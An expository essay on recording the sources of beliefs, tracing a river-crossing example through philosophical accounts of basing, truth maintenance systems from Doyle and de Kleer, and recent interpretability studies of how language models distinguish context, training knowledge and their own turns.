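# Belief provenance in symbolic AI and source attribution in language models

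## What it means to record the source of a claim

The provenance of a belief is the history of how people, documents and inferences produced it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), a note from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance for data in general as information about the people, things and activities involved in making something, which readers can use to judge how far to trust it. From the 1970s onwards, researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, wrote programs that kept this information for each belief. Language models have no component that does this, but their input mixes claims from many sources, and a good answer often depends on keeping those claims apart.

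This example shows the distinctions involved in recording a claim's source. A traveller wants to cross a river. Anna, who lives nearby, says that the bridge is closed. A notice at the quay reads "Bridge closed". The traveller's old map shows the bridge as open. The traveller concludes that the bridge is closed and that they should take the ferry.

### Four questions about one claim

Someone who asks where the claim about the bridge "comes from" may want to know any of four things. The first is its holder, the person, character or system to whom we attribute it. Anna holds that the bridge is closed, and by the end the traveller does too. The mapmaker held that it was open, at least when drawing the map. The second is its support, the premises and inferences that a belief rests on. The ferry plan rests on the belief that the bridge is closed (and on unspoken premises, such as that the ferry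 is running), and that belief rests on Anna's word and the notice. The third is its origin, the speaker, document, training text or earlier output that supplied the content. In this case, the origins are Anna's remark and a painted board. The fourth is endorsement, which means treating a claim as true in one's own answers and reasoning, as opposed to reporting it. The traveller endorses the claim that the bridge is closed but only reports what the map shows.

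In the story the answers sit so close together that they look like one. Small changes pull them apart.

Suppose that after the conversation, an engineer persuades Anna that the bridge has reopened, so she no longer believes the claim. The traveller still believes it because of the same remark and notice, and still heads for the ferry.

Or suppose the traveller remembers that Anna likes practical jokes and stops treating her word as evidence. Only the notice now supports the belief. But Anna was serious this time and still holds the claim, the traveller still endorses it, and it is still true that the news came from both sources.

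The origin of a premise can also change while the reasoning stays the same. Perhaps Anna never went near the bridge and got the news from the notice. The traveller, unaware of this, draws the same conclusion from the same two premises, but both premises now come from the notice, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

Suppose a traveller trusts the map over Anna. Asked what Anna thinks, the traveller correctly answers that she thinks the bridge is closed, repeats her reasons, and then walks to the bridge anyway. The traveller does not endorse Anna's belief, but that belief, her grounds for it and the route by which the news came are the same as before.

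Support is the hardest of the four to define, because having a reason for a belief is different from holding the belief for that reason. Philosophers call the second relation basing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses treat basing as causal, meaning that the reason has to produce or sustain the belief. But not every causal link counts as basing. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is not evidence for it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional alternative, in which a belief is based on a reason if, roughly, the person would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.

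The traveller's case is a problem for that test. Removing either Anna's remark or the notice leaves the belief in place, because the other still supports it. Neither reason therefore seems to matter, even though the belief has no other support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone would keep it upright. Researchers who remove information from inside a language model run into the same problem in practice.

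People also forget where they learned something and still believe it. Most of us cannot say how we learned that tigers are native to Asia. It seems harsh to call the belief unjustified because of this, though some philosophers hold that justification requires a reason the believer still has. Symbolic AI addressed this problem with truth maintenance systems, program modules that record the reasons for each belief and update beliefs when their reasons change. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains that such a system can trace any assertion back to the assertions that produced it. Other programs kept a separate set of propositions, called a belief space, for each holder, so that Anna's opinions, for example, were not treated as the program's own.

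### What a language model has to work with

A language model could be in the traveller's position. A user types in what Anna said, a search tool returns the wording of the notice, an attached document describes the old map, and the model itself recommended the ferry in an earlier reply.

The model handles all of this as tokens, units of text about the size of a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. The computation uses two stores of information, the parameters and the context. The parameters are the numbers fixed by training, and they hold whatever the model learned from its training text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls this parametric knowledge. As with the tigers,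 ordinary training doesn't attach a list of source pages to these facts. The context is the text that the model has received or produced in the current session.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, explains that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. Software converts the list of messages into one string and inserts special tokens that mark where each user or model turn starts and ends. Anna's remark, the notice, the map and the model's own advice about the ferry therefore arrive in the same form, and the only formal difference between them is a few extra tokens. The marker for the model's turn does not guarantee that the model wrote all of it, because a developer can write the opening words of the answer and have the model continue from there, a technique known as prefill.

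As the model processes the stream it computes, for each token and in each of its layers, a long list of numbers. These are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe the main channel for them, the residual stream, as a running sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer ℓ takes the total h from the layer before and adds two terms:

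h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term mostly moves information from one token position to another. The MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms the information at each position and often adds facts learned in training. If the model links the word "closed" to Anna, that link is somewhere in these sums, and it can affect the answer only if a later step uses it.

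### Reading a property and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers usually look for such a tie with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To learn whether a model distinguishes Anna's claims from those of public notices, they would run it on many texts of both kinds, save the activations, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are fitted weights, and g turns the score into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the property, but it can also arise because remarks by named people use different words from notices, or because a flexible enough classifier finds patterns in noise. To check whether the probe is fitting noise, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random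 labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one.

A probe that passes every such check is still the researcher's tool and separate from the model. It takes the whole list of activations as input and is trained to find the property, while the model's later layers may use quite different parts of the list. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and play no further role.

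To test whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers change those activations during a run and see whether the behaviour changes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a simple case. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The experimenters also run the model on a parallel text in which the colour is red. They copy one small slice of the activations from that run into the blue run at the moment of answering and change nothing else. The answer becomes "red", so the slice carries a value that the answer depends on.

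Other interventions delete. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, one can subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the behaviour changes after the deletion, the deleted information probably contributed to it, provided the deletion did no other damage. Unchanged behaviour is much less conclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another route through the network may be producing it. Similarly, a traveller who loses Anna's word can still rely on the notice.

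*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examines how far models use information that researchers can read from their activations. The researchers gave models a false claim in two wordings, one stating that the grass is definitely purple and the other passing it on as an unverified rumour, and recorded whether the model answered purple or green. Firm wording made purple more likely. On colour questions, the researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked the wording, then swapped the values along it between matched firm and doubtful prompts, at eight layers in turn. By a measure that adds the effects of swapping both ways, this closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Random swaps had almost no effect, so the models in these experiments do use the information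 that the researchers can read.

The result was different for questions about states and countries. A direction learned from one of these topics separated firm from doubtful wording in the other almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wording also shifted the choice between context and memory by 0.45 on one topic and 0.49 on the other. But intervening along the direction shifted that choice by at most 0.038 at any layer. Part of the contrast with the colour tests may come from a gentler intervention, since these tests changed one layer at a time and the colour tests changed eight. Even so, if being able to read the distinction along a direction meant that the model used that direction, the intervention should have had a sizeable effect.

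*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same result with a probe for truth. The team broke the activations of a Gemma model into thousands of component features and ranked them twice, once by how closely each feature lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to that feature. The two rankings had little in common. Deleting 16 features near the top of both flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. When the team chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for features high in both rankings against 8.5% for probe-only features, so probe-only features affect the answers more than the first results suggest.

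### Three contrasts that go by the same names

Researchers use "belief" and "source" for several things when they study language models, and a result about one may not hold for the others. Suppose a model wrote "Anna thinks the bridge is closed" two replies ago. This sentence raises three questions, whose answers can occur in any combination: whether Anna's belief agrees with what the conversation presents as fact, whether the bridge being closed agrees with what the model learned in training, and whether the model can recognize the sentence as its own.

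Steele and colleagues told models that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is actually red. Capable models answer blue when asked what Anna believes and red when asked what color the cup is. In a related test, where models had to work out a character's belief from what she could see, those with about 3 billion parameters failed and those with about 7 billion succeeded. In these tests, both the character's belief and the facts come from the text, so success shows that a model can keep track of who believes what, but not what it would endorse on a subject it had already learned about.

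The purple grass example belongs to the contrast between context and training. Augenstein notes that models often ignore text in their context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates these conflicts between context and memory from conflicts between parts of the context, and both from inconsistencies within memory, which show up when a model gives different answers to the same question after it is reworded. Anna's remark and the old map conflict within the context, because both are in the prompt. The conflict would be between context and memory if the map had been in the training data instead.

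The distinction between a model's own words and other people's depends on who wrote them, whatever they are about. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system message (the developer's standing instructions), changing only the label. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the model's own turn from the other two. When asked who wrote the message, only seven of those 13 identified it as their own. This is another case of information being present in a model without being available for every purpose.

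Such labels also change what models do. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and repeated it verbatim as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 settings, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The comparison prompts did not repeat the claim, so some of the increase could come from repetition or from separating the claim from the surrounding text. When the team tested these factors separately in one model, a plain boundary around the claim accounted for part of the increase and the role label for more.

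Both experiments test the label on a text, and in both, someone other than the model could have written the text labelled as the model's. Recognising who actually wrote a text is harder, because a prefill is labelled as the model's output even though the model didn't write it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models can tell their own output from a prefill by using a trace of what they had been about to write. Lindsey describes this ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

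## How truth maintenance systems recorded reasons for beliefs

A program that plans the traveller's river crossing has to draw conclusions, such as that the traveller should take the ferry, and keep track of which conclusions still stand when new information comes in. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, assigned the second task to a separate module, whose basic operation is to attach a justification to a fact. A justification is a stored record that one belief follows from certain others. McAllester (1990), in the survey *Truth Maintenance*, concluded that the idea of a separate module had been more influential than any particular mechanism inside it. Researchers went on to build quite different mechanisms, and the choice of mechanism affects what a program can report to its user about where a belief came from.

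### A solver that infers and a module that records

The problem solver is the part of the program that draws conclusions, and it contains the rules about bridges, ferries and timetables. Each time it infers something, it sends the module a justification that names the new belief and the beliefs it came from, sometimes with a comment describing the inference. The module uses all the justifications received so far to work out which beliefs are supported, and the solver checks the result before it infers anything else.

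The module needs no knowledge of the subject. In an example from de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), the solver infers that *a* has property Q from the statements that *a* has property P and that everything with property P also has property Q. To do this, it has to match the parts of the two statements. The module treats all three statements as indivisible symbols and stores only that the third follows from the other two, so the record has the same form whatever the subject. Reiter and de Kleer (1987) accordingly describe an architecture that combines a domain-specific reasoner with a domain-independent module.

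A program can follow recorded justifications in either direction. It can trace "take the ferry" back to the closed bridge, and from there to Anna's remark and the notice. It can also trace forward from Anna's remark to everything it concluded using that remark. The backward trace provides the material for an explanation. Northwestern University's *Truth Maintenance Systems* (2008), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the need for explanations with a medical program whose only output is advice to cut out the patient's heart.

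### Beliefs that are in or out

Doyle's system gives each belief a node, labeled "in" if the program currently holds the belief and "out" if it does not. An "in" label is the closest these systems come to endorsing a belief, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief is true. An "out" label doesn't mean that the program believes the opposite, because a belief and its negation have separate nodes. If "there is a storm" and "there is no storm" are both out, the program takes no position on whether there is a storm, and if both are in, it has a contradiction to deal with.

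A justification has an in-list, an out-list and a conclusion. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, a modern reconstruction of Doyle's system, writes it as

⟨I | O → c⟩

The justification is valid when every node in the in-list I is in and every node in the out-list O is out. Whenever it is valid, the conclusion c has to be in. The traveller's reasoning about the ferry becomes

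⟨the timetable lists a sailing | there is a storm → the ferry runs⟩

The program concludes that the ferry runs unless it believes there is a storm, so it needs no evidence of good weather. Doyle's first description of the system already allowed a belief to rest on the absence of another belief. This makes the reasoning non-monotonic, which means that new information can remove old conclusions as well as add new ones.

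The rest of the traveller's reasoning needs no out-lists:

- ⟨Anna's remark | – → the bridge is closed⟩
- ⟨the notice | – → the bridge is closed⟩
- ⟨the bridge is closed, the ferry runs | – → take the ferry⟩

Anna's remark, the notice and the timetable are premises. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid, so all three nodes are in. Nothing supports a storm, so that node is out. Therefore "the bridge is closed", "the ferry runs" and "take the ferry" are all in.

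"The bridge is closed" has two valid justifications, Anna's remark and the notice. In such cases, Doyle's system picks one as the node's current support and keeps a record of the other. If it picks Anna's remark, the program will cite Anna as its reason for believing that the bridge is closed, even though the notice alone would have been enough.

Now suppose that a radio forecast predicts a gale. The solver adds the forecast as a premise, together with a justification for "there is a storm" that has the forecast in its in-list and "the harbour master has given the all-clear" in its out-list. Doyle described the updating procedure informally. In Beck's reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

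1. If the conclusion of the new justification is already in, store the justification and stop.
2. If the new justification is not valid, store it along with a node that makes it fail, and stop.
3. Otherwise set the conclusion to "unknown", and do the same to every node whose label depends on it, directly or through other nodes.
4. Assign the labels that the known nodes force. A node is in if one of its justifications is valid and out if all of them fail.
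5. If some nodes are still unknown, choose labels for them provisionally, and reopen any choice that clashes with another.

The storm's justification is valid, so the system rechecks the labels on "there is a storm", "the ferry runs" and "take the ferry". It labels the storm "in". The ferry's only justification now fails, so "the ferry runs" goes "out", and so does "take the ferry", which depends on it. The closed bridge keeps its label because it doesn't depend on the weather. If the harbour master later gives the all-clear, the storm goes "out" and the ferry and the plan to take it come back "in". The solver doesn't have to repeat any inference because the system has kept the justifications.

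### Why a belief may not support itself

A closed bridge is a good reason to expect a queue at the ferry, and the queue is a good reason to suspect that the bridge is closed, so a solver could reasonably report both inferences. Even if the program had no remark from Anna and no notice, those two justifications would allow a labelling in which both beliefs are in, supported only by each other.

To exclude this, the system requires support to be well-founded. In Beck's version of the condition, all the nodes that are in can be arranged in a sequence so that each has a valid justification whose in-list nodes all come earlier. The traveller's beliefs can be arranged this way, with the premises first, then the closed bridge and the running ferry, then the plan. If the queue and the closed bridge are supported only by each other, no such sequence exists, because each would have to come before the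 other. *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) gives an equivalent requirement, that every belief have a finite, non-circular argument from the information the system started with. Beck calls a set of in nodes admissible if it is well-founded and includes the conclusion of every valid justification.

A program can break this rule by looking for new support too early. Suppose the belief that the bridge is closed loses the support of both Anna's remark and the notice, and the system immediately looks for another justification. It will find the belief that there is a queue, which is still in because the system hasn't updated it yet, and will put the belief about the bridge back in, supported by its own consequence. The Northwestern slides show the same failure in a small network. Their procedure avoids it by taking out everything that relied on the lost belief before searching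 for alternative support.

Out-lists cause a different problem. Suppose a solver reports that the traveller should take the ferry unless the plan is to walk to the next bridge, and should walk to the next bridge unless the plan is to take the ferry. This gives two admissible sets, one for each plan, and the program's choice between them can depend on the order in which the information arrived. Other cases have no admissible set. For example, suppose the quay is quiet unless there is a crowd, but a quiet quay attracts a crowd. If "the quay is quiet" is in, then "there is a crowd" is also in, so "the quay is quiet" should be out. If it is out, nothing attracts a crowd, so it should be in. Beck shows that the updating procedure never finishes on a pair of justifications like this.

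Doyle showed in 1983 that a program can check whether a proposed set of beliefs is admissible in time proportional to the cube of the number of possible elements, but he didn't know whether a program could always construct such a set efficiently. In 1990, Charles Elkan published a theorem, cited by Beck, that deciding whether an admissible set exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

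### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Recorded reasons also help when a program discovers that one of its beliefs must be wrong. Shapiro gives the example of a program that has stored a hundred assertions and finds a contradiction on adding one more. Without a record of dependencies, the program can only use chronological backtracking, in which it removes the hundredth assertion and tries again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on, although the most recent additions may have nothing to do with the problem. With a record, it can use dependency-directed backtracking, in which it follows the justifications from the contradiction directly back to the assertions that produced it.

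De Kleer uses a deliberately artificial puzzle to show how recording dependencies avoids repeated work. Three variables can each be 0 or 1, and the program must compute an enormous factorial for each variable before checking whether neighbouring results differ. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 factorials, and chronological backtracking takes 14. A program that records what each result depended on can reuse those results, so it computes only six factorials, one for each value of each variable.

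To show how Doyle's system removes a contradiction, we can add the map to the record and state the assumptions behind the traveller's trust. Suppose the program assumes that Anna is reliable unless it believes she is joking, and that the map is current unless it believes the map is outdated. Anna's remark and her reliability together support the belief that the bridge is closed, while the assumption that the map is current supports the belief that the bridge is open. The solver has given the module a rule that "closed" and "open" together lead to a special node called a contradiction, and that node has just become "in".

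The system traces the current support of the contradiction back to its assumptions. In Doyle's system, an assumption is any node whose current support has something in its out-list, so in this case the trace finds "Anna is reliable" and "the map is current". It then picks one as the culprit, say the map. It can't simply delete this belief, which has a valid justification. What it does is supply a reason for the thing the belief was counting on not to be so:

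⟨Anna is reliable | – → the map is outdated⟩

When "the map is outdated" comes in, "the map is current" goes out, and then "the bridge is open" and the contradiction go out too. If the system had picked Anna as the culprit, the belief that the bridge was closed would have remained, supported by the notice, and the system would have had to backtrack again to deal with it.

The repair removes the contradiction but distorts the record. Someone who later looks up why the program believes the map is outdated will find that the recorded reason is Anna's reliability. The backtracking procedure added that justification in the same form as the others, although the solver never made the inference. Beck notes that justifications added this way can produce sets of beliefs that the original ones would not have allowed.

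The records don't determine which belief to blame for a contradiction. According to Shapiro, all these systems can find the possible culprits, but how to choose among them is much less clear. One system Shapiro describes leaves the choice to the user.

Another reason McAllester doubted the technique's practical value was that it helps most when a program has considered its choices in a poor order. A search that orders its choices carefully and checks their consequences as it goes may already avoid most of the wasted work, and McAllester knew of no evidence that jumping back to the source of a failure still helped in such a search. Storing a new constraint after every failure can also fill the memory with an exponential number of constraints.

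### Labelling beliefs with the assumptions they need

De Kleer came to truth maintenance through programs that analysed electronic circuits. One of them, LOCAL, looked for faults by assuming that each component worked and predicting how the device should behave. When two predictions disagreed, at least one of the components they relied on had to be faulty. To choose the most informative next measurement, the program had to hold conflicting predictions at the same time and track which components each depended on. Doyle's system was poorly suited to this because it maintained a single set of beliefs and tried to keep that set free of contradictions. Even switching temporarily to another set was awkward, because the direct way to make the system drop an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, and nobody could remove the contradiction afterwards.

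The assumption-based system records the circumstances under which each belief would hold, instead of keeping a single set of beliefs and marking each node in or out. An assumption is a decision to take something for granted, and an environment is a set of assumptions. A belief holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. Each node has a label, which is a list of environments in which its belief holds. An environment from which a contradiction follows is called a nogood.

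For the traveller there are four assumptions:

- A: Anna is reliable.
- B: the map is current.
- C: the notice is reliable.
- D: the timetable is right.

The fact that Anna made her remark is not in dispute, and neither is the wording of the notice, so these are premises and hold in every environment, including the empty one. What the traveller assumes is that they are good guides to the state of the bridge. Given A, Anna's remark shows that the bridge is closed. Given C, so does the notice. The label of "the bridge is closed" is therefore {A}, {C}, which means that either assumption is enough by itself. "The bridge is open" gets {B} and "the ferry runs" gets {D}. (De Kleer's basic system has no out-lists, so the weather drops out of the example.)

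To compute the label of a belief that follows from several others, the system takes one environment from the label of each, in every possible combination, and merges them. For a conclusion with antecedents 1 to m, the result is

{E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₘ : each Eᵢ is in the label of antecedent i}

If the conclusion has more than one justification, the system does this for each of them and pools the results in one list. It then deletes every environment that contains a nogood or another environment on the list. If the conclusion's label has changed, the system repeats the calculation for any beliefs that depend on that conclusion.

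"Take the ferry" follows from "the bridge is closed", which rests on {A} or {C}, and "the ferry runs", which rests on {D}. Merging these sets gives {A,D} and {C,D}. The contradiction follows from "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open", which rests on {B}, so merging gives {A,B} and {B,C}. These last two sets are the nogoods, meaning that the traveller can't trust both Anna and the map, or both the map and the notice.

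Four assumptions allow 16 environments. Six contain a nogood, which leaves ten consistent ones. The bridge is closed in six of these and open in two. In the other two, the empty environment and D alone, neither conclusion follows. The label of "the bridge is closed" covers all six with two short entries, because whatever follows from {A} also follows from any consistent environment that includes A.

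To find out whether a belief holds under given assumptions, the system checks whether some environment in the belief's label is a subset of them. Suppose the traveller trusts Anna, the notice and the timetable. {A,D} is a subset of {A,C,D}, so the traveller should take the ferry. If the traveller trusts only the map and the timetable, neither {A,D} nor {C,D} is a subset of {B,D}, so the plan doesn't hold. The check was fast because de Kleer's program stored each environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption, so it could merge or compare two environments in a few basic machine operations.

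Switching from trusting Anna to trusting the map therefore requires no relabelling or backtracking. The labels record what follows from each set of assumptions, but not which set the program endorses, so the solver or the traveller still has to choose one.

### What makes a label correct

De Kleer's procedure guarantees that after each update every label has four properties, each of which rules out a particular mistake about the bridge.

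A label is sound if the belief follows from every environment in it. Adding {D} to the label of "the bridge is closed" would make the label unsound, because the timetable is irrelevant to whether the bridge is closed. A label is consistent if no environment in it is contradictory. A belief that depended on both Anna and the map, such as "both of my usual guides are right today", would have {A,B} as the only candidate for its label. Because {A,B} is a nogood, the label would be empty, and the belief would hold in no consistent environment.

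A label is complete if every consistent environment from which the belief follows contains one of the label's environments. If the label for "the bridge is closed" held only {A}, the belief would seem to fail for a traveller who distrusts Anna but trusts the notice. Finally, a label is minimal if none of its environments contains another. The label {A}, {C}, {A,D} is sound, consistent and complete, but {A,D} is redundant and wrongly suggests that the timetable is relevant.

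The traveller has two sufficient reasons, which is a problem for tests that remove one reason at a time. Together, these properties solve it. The label lists {A} and {C} separately, so it shows that each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

This system doesn't need special treatment for beliefs that support each other in a circle. If the belief that the bridge is closed and the belief that there is a queue at the ferry are supported only by each other, neither has an environment to pass on, so both labels stay empty. If the bridge belief then gets {A} from Anna, the queue belief gets {A} too. When {A} is passed back to the bridge belief, it adds nothing new, and the updating stops.

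### When one source copies another

Now suppose the painter of the notice relied only on Anna's word. The notice then shows that the bridge is closed only if Anna was right and the painter repeated her words faithfully. Assumption C, the reliability of the notice, now covers only the painter's copying, and the solver reports that the notice supports the claim that the bridge is closed given both A and C.

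The candidates for the label of "the bridge is closed" are {A}, from Anna directly, and {A,C}, from the notice. The second contains the first, so the system deletes it. The apparent second source has disappeared, and the change carries through to everything that depended on it:

| Belief | Notice independent of Anna | Notice copied from Anna |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | {A}, {C} | {A} |
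| The bridge is open | {B} | {B} |
| The ferry runs | {D} | {D} |
| Take the ferry | {A,D}, {C,D} | {A,D} |
| Contradiction (nogoods) | {A,B}, {B,C} | {A,B} |

A traveller who stops trusting Anna still has a reason to take the ferry if the notice is independent, but not if it was copied from her remark. If it was copied, the nogood {B,C} no longer holds either, because the map can be current even when the notice faithfully copies a mistaken remark.

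This only works if the solver has a record of the copying. If the traveller had at first believed that the notice was independent, the system would already hold a justification leading from C alone to the closed bridge, and adding the new one would leave {C} in the label. The solver would have to remove the old justification, which de Kleer advises against. If that justification contributed to a nogood, the system may have to restore other nogoods that it had discarded as redundant and then reconsider every label. The recommended method is to attach an extra assumption to any justification that might turn out to be wrong. If the solver had recorded the independence of the notice as an assumption I, the label would have been {A}, {C,I}. When the solver received information about the copying, it would declare I contradictory, which would remove {C,I} from the label. The new justification would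 add only {A,C}, which is redundant because the label already contains {A}. But the solver must have allowed for this possibility in advance.

The absorption also discards something. The label no longer shows that the notice had any part in the matter, although it is still a fact about the traveller's morning that a painted board said so. De Kleer's nodes keep their justifications alongside their labels, so the route through the notice remains on file. The label gives the assumptions that a belief ultimately needs and the justifications give the steps by which the solver reached it, and a complete account of where the belief came from takes both. (Provenance polynomials, a later notation from database research, can keep both routes in a single expression.)

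### The cost of keeping every combination

Some theorists have questioned whether a reasoner needs to keep its reasons at all, and keeping them takes computing resources. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, which is 16 for the traveller and about 10³⁰¹ for a program with 1,000 assumptions. De Kleer still considered the system practical at that size because it never lists every environment. Labels contain only the smallest ones, and a small nogood rules out a great many at once. For example, if two of the 1,000 assumptions contradict each other, that nogood rules out a quarter of all the environments.

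This works as long as the labels stay short. They can grow long when facts have more than one independent source, which is the kind of corroboration a record of sources should capture. Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts and the program has two independent sources for each. That takes only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications, but the plan's label needs an entry for every way of choosing one source per fact, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. None contains another, so the system can't drop any.

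De Kleer and McAllester assessed this risk differently. De Kleer argued that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system through all 2ⁿ environments, unless the problem takes that much work to set up or really has that many solutions. McAllester replied, in effect, that exponential behaviour is easy to produce even with simple if-then rules that contain no circles. Both can be right about the plan with 20 facts. It comes nowhere near all 2⁴⁰ of its environments and in a sense has a million solutions, but a program that has to store them will still have difficulty.

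McAllester's preferred alternative was Boolean constraint propagation. The user names a set of premises, and the system marks each statement true, false or unknown by applying one stored constraint at a time until nothing further follows. If every constraint is a clause (a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold), query time grows at most in proportion to the total size of the constraints. The assumption-based method gives the same answers about whether a statement follows from given premises, but it can need exponential time and memory for a single query.

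Propagation is fast because it doesn't try to find every conclusion that follows from the constraints. Suppose the traveller gets across if the bridge is open and also if it isn't, so the traveller must get across. While the state of the bridge is unknown, neither constraint yields anything alone, so propagation leaves the result marked as unknown.

McAllester saw two reasons to still choose the exponential, assumption-based method. When labels stay small, looking up an answer in them is faster than marking all the statements again for each new set of premises. Labels also give the smallest sets of assumptions that would yield a given result, which a single run of propagation doesn't. This helps in diagnosing faults, where the smallest set of broken parts that would explain the symptoms is usually the best place to start. For ordinary searches that list the solutions to a set of constraints,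 McAllester knew of no demonstration that the assumption-based method was faster than conventional backtracking.

### What the module cannot know

Whichever method it uses, the module depends entirely on what the solver reports. De Kleer traced many problems to solvers that checked the state of their beliefs and acted on it without reporting this to the module. Suppose the solver finds that "take the ferry" currently holds and therefore doesn't search for a bus. The absence of a bus from the traveller's plans now depends on the ferry, but no justification records this. If the ferry plan fails, nothing in the module will prompt the solver to search for a bus. De Kleer proposed a stricter protocol, under which the solver may use only the content of a belief and must report every decision about what to work on next.

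The solver also has to recognise when two statements are the same. Suppose Anna says that the bridge is closed, and a notice reads "Bridge closed". If the solver gives these statements separate nodes, one will have the label {A} and the other {C}. A ferry plan that rests on Anna's node will then appear to have a single source, although the notice also supports it. The module can't correct this, because it treats the two statements as different symbols. De Kleer calls it crucial that the same piece of information always goes to the same node, and makes the solver responsible for this.

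The record can also omit the rules that the solver applies. Shapiro explains that in Doyle's kind of system, if a program infers C from A, B and the rule "if A and B, then C", the justification of C includes A and B but not the rule. If a traveller asks what the ferry plan is based on, the system will therefore cite the bridge closure and the timetable, but not the rule that one should take a ferry when a bridge is closed. McAllester's logic-based variant stores the rule as well.

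Finally, the module cannot distinguish a good reason from a bad one. If the solver supplies "it is Tuesday" as the reason the bridge is closed, the module records the justification and updates the labels just as it would for Anna's remark. In 1983 Doyle called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance", and corrected the widespread impression that the system kept a program's beliefs consistent. It ensures only that the beliefs fit the recorded justifications. "The bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open" can both stay in indefinitely if the solver never marks them as conflicting.

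## What happens to conclusions when their support is withdrawn

Suppose the ferry company tells the traveller that the timetable at the quay is last year's. A program with a complete record of reasons can work out which conclusions depended on the timetable. It should withdraw all of those and no others. We can call this the retraction test.

In de Kleer's notation, the system deletes every environment that contains the withdrawn assumption, then drops any belief whose label is empty. If D, the assumption that the timetable is reliable, is withdrawn, "take the ferry" loses both of its environments, {A,D} and {C,D}, and is dropped. "The bridge is closed" keeps {A} and {C}, so it remains.

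A reasoner can fail the test by keeping a conclusion that has lost its last support, or by dropping one that still has some. A program can avoid the first error by wiping its memory at every retraction, or the second by ignoring retractions, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. A dropped conclusion isn't necessarily false, just as Doyle's "out" label doesn't mean "false".

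The test assumes that a reasoner ought to give up a belief that has lost its support. Some philosophers deny this.

### Harman's case against keeping reasons

According to Feldman's (1989) review of Gilbert Harman's book *Change in View*, a foundations theory of belief requires people to keep track of their original justifications and abandon beliefs that lack an adequate one. People mostly can't remember their justifications, so they would have to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman also thought they shouldn't try to remember them, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. He preferred a coherence theory, under which people should give up a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it are no good.

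Harman also appealed to experiments in which people kept beliefs after the evidence for them was discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave each participant two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The experimenters then told participants that the case studies were fictitious, but their beliefs about firefighters persisted. According to Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Harman took such results to mean that people don't keep track of which beliefs justify which, and so can't tell when new evidence undermines an old belief.

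That claim describes what people do, and concluding that they are right to do it requires a further step. In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) identifies this step as the argument that one of two methods of revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. An argument of this form applies at most to reasoners who find the method hard, which excludes a program that can store a million justifications.

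The firefighter experiments are also awkward for Harman's own coherence theory. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that the participants were irrational even by that theory's standard, because the debriefing gave them positive grounds for rejecting their evidence. A defender of Harman could answer that the participants didn't realise their belief rested on the case studies. But then people can follow the theory's rule for abandoning a belief only if they remember what it rested on, so they still need to keep track of support in exactly the cases that the retraction test covers.

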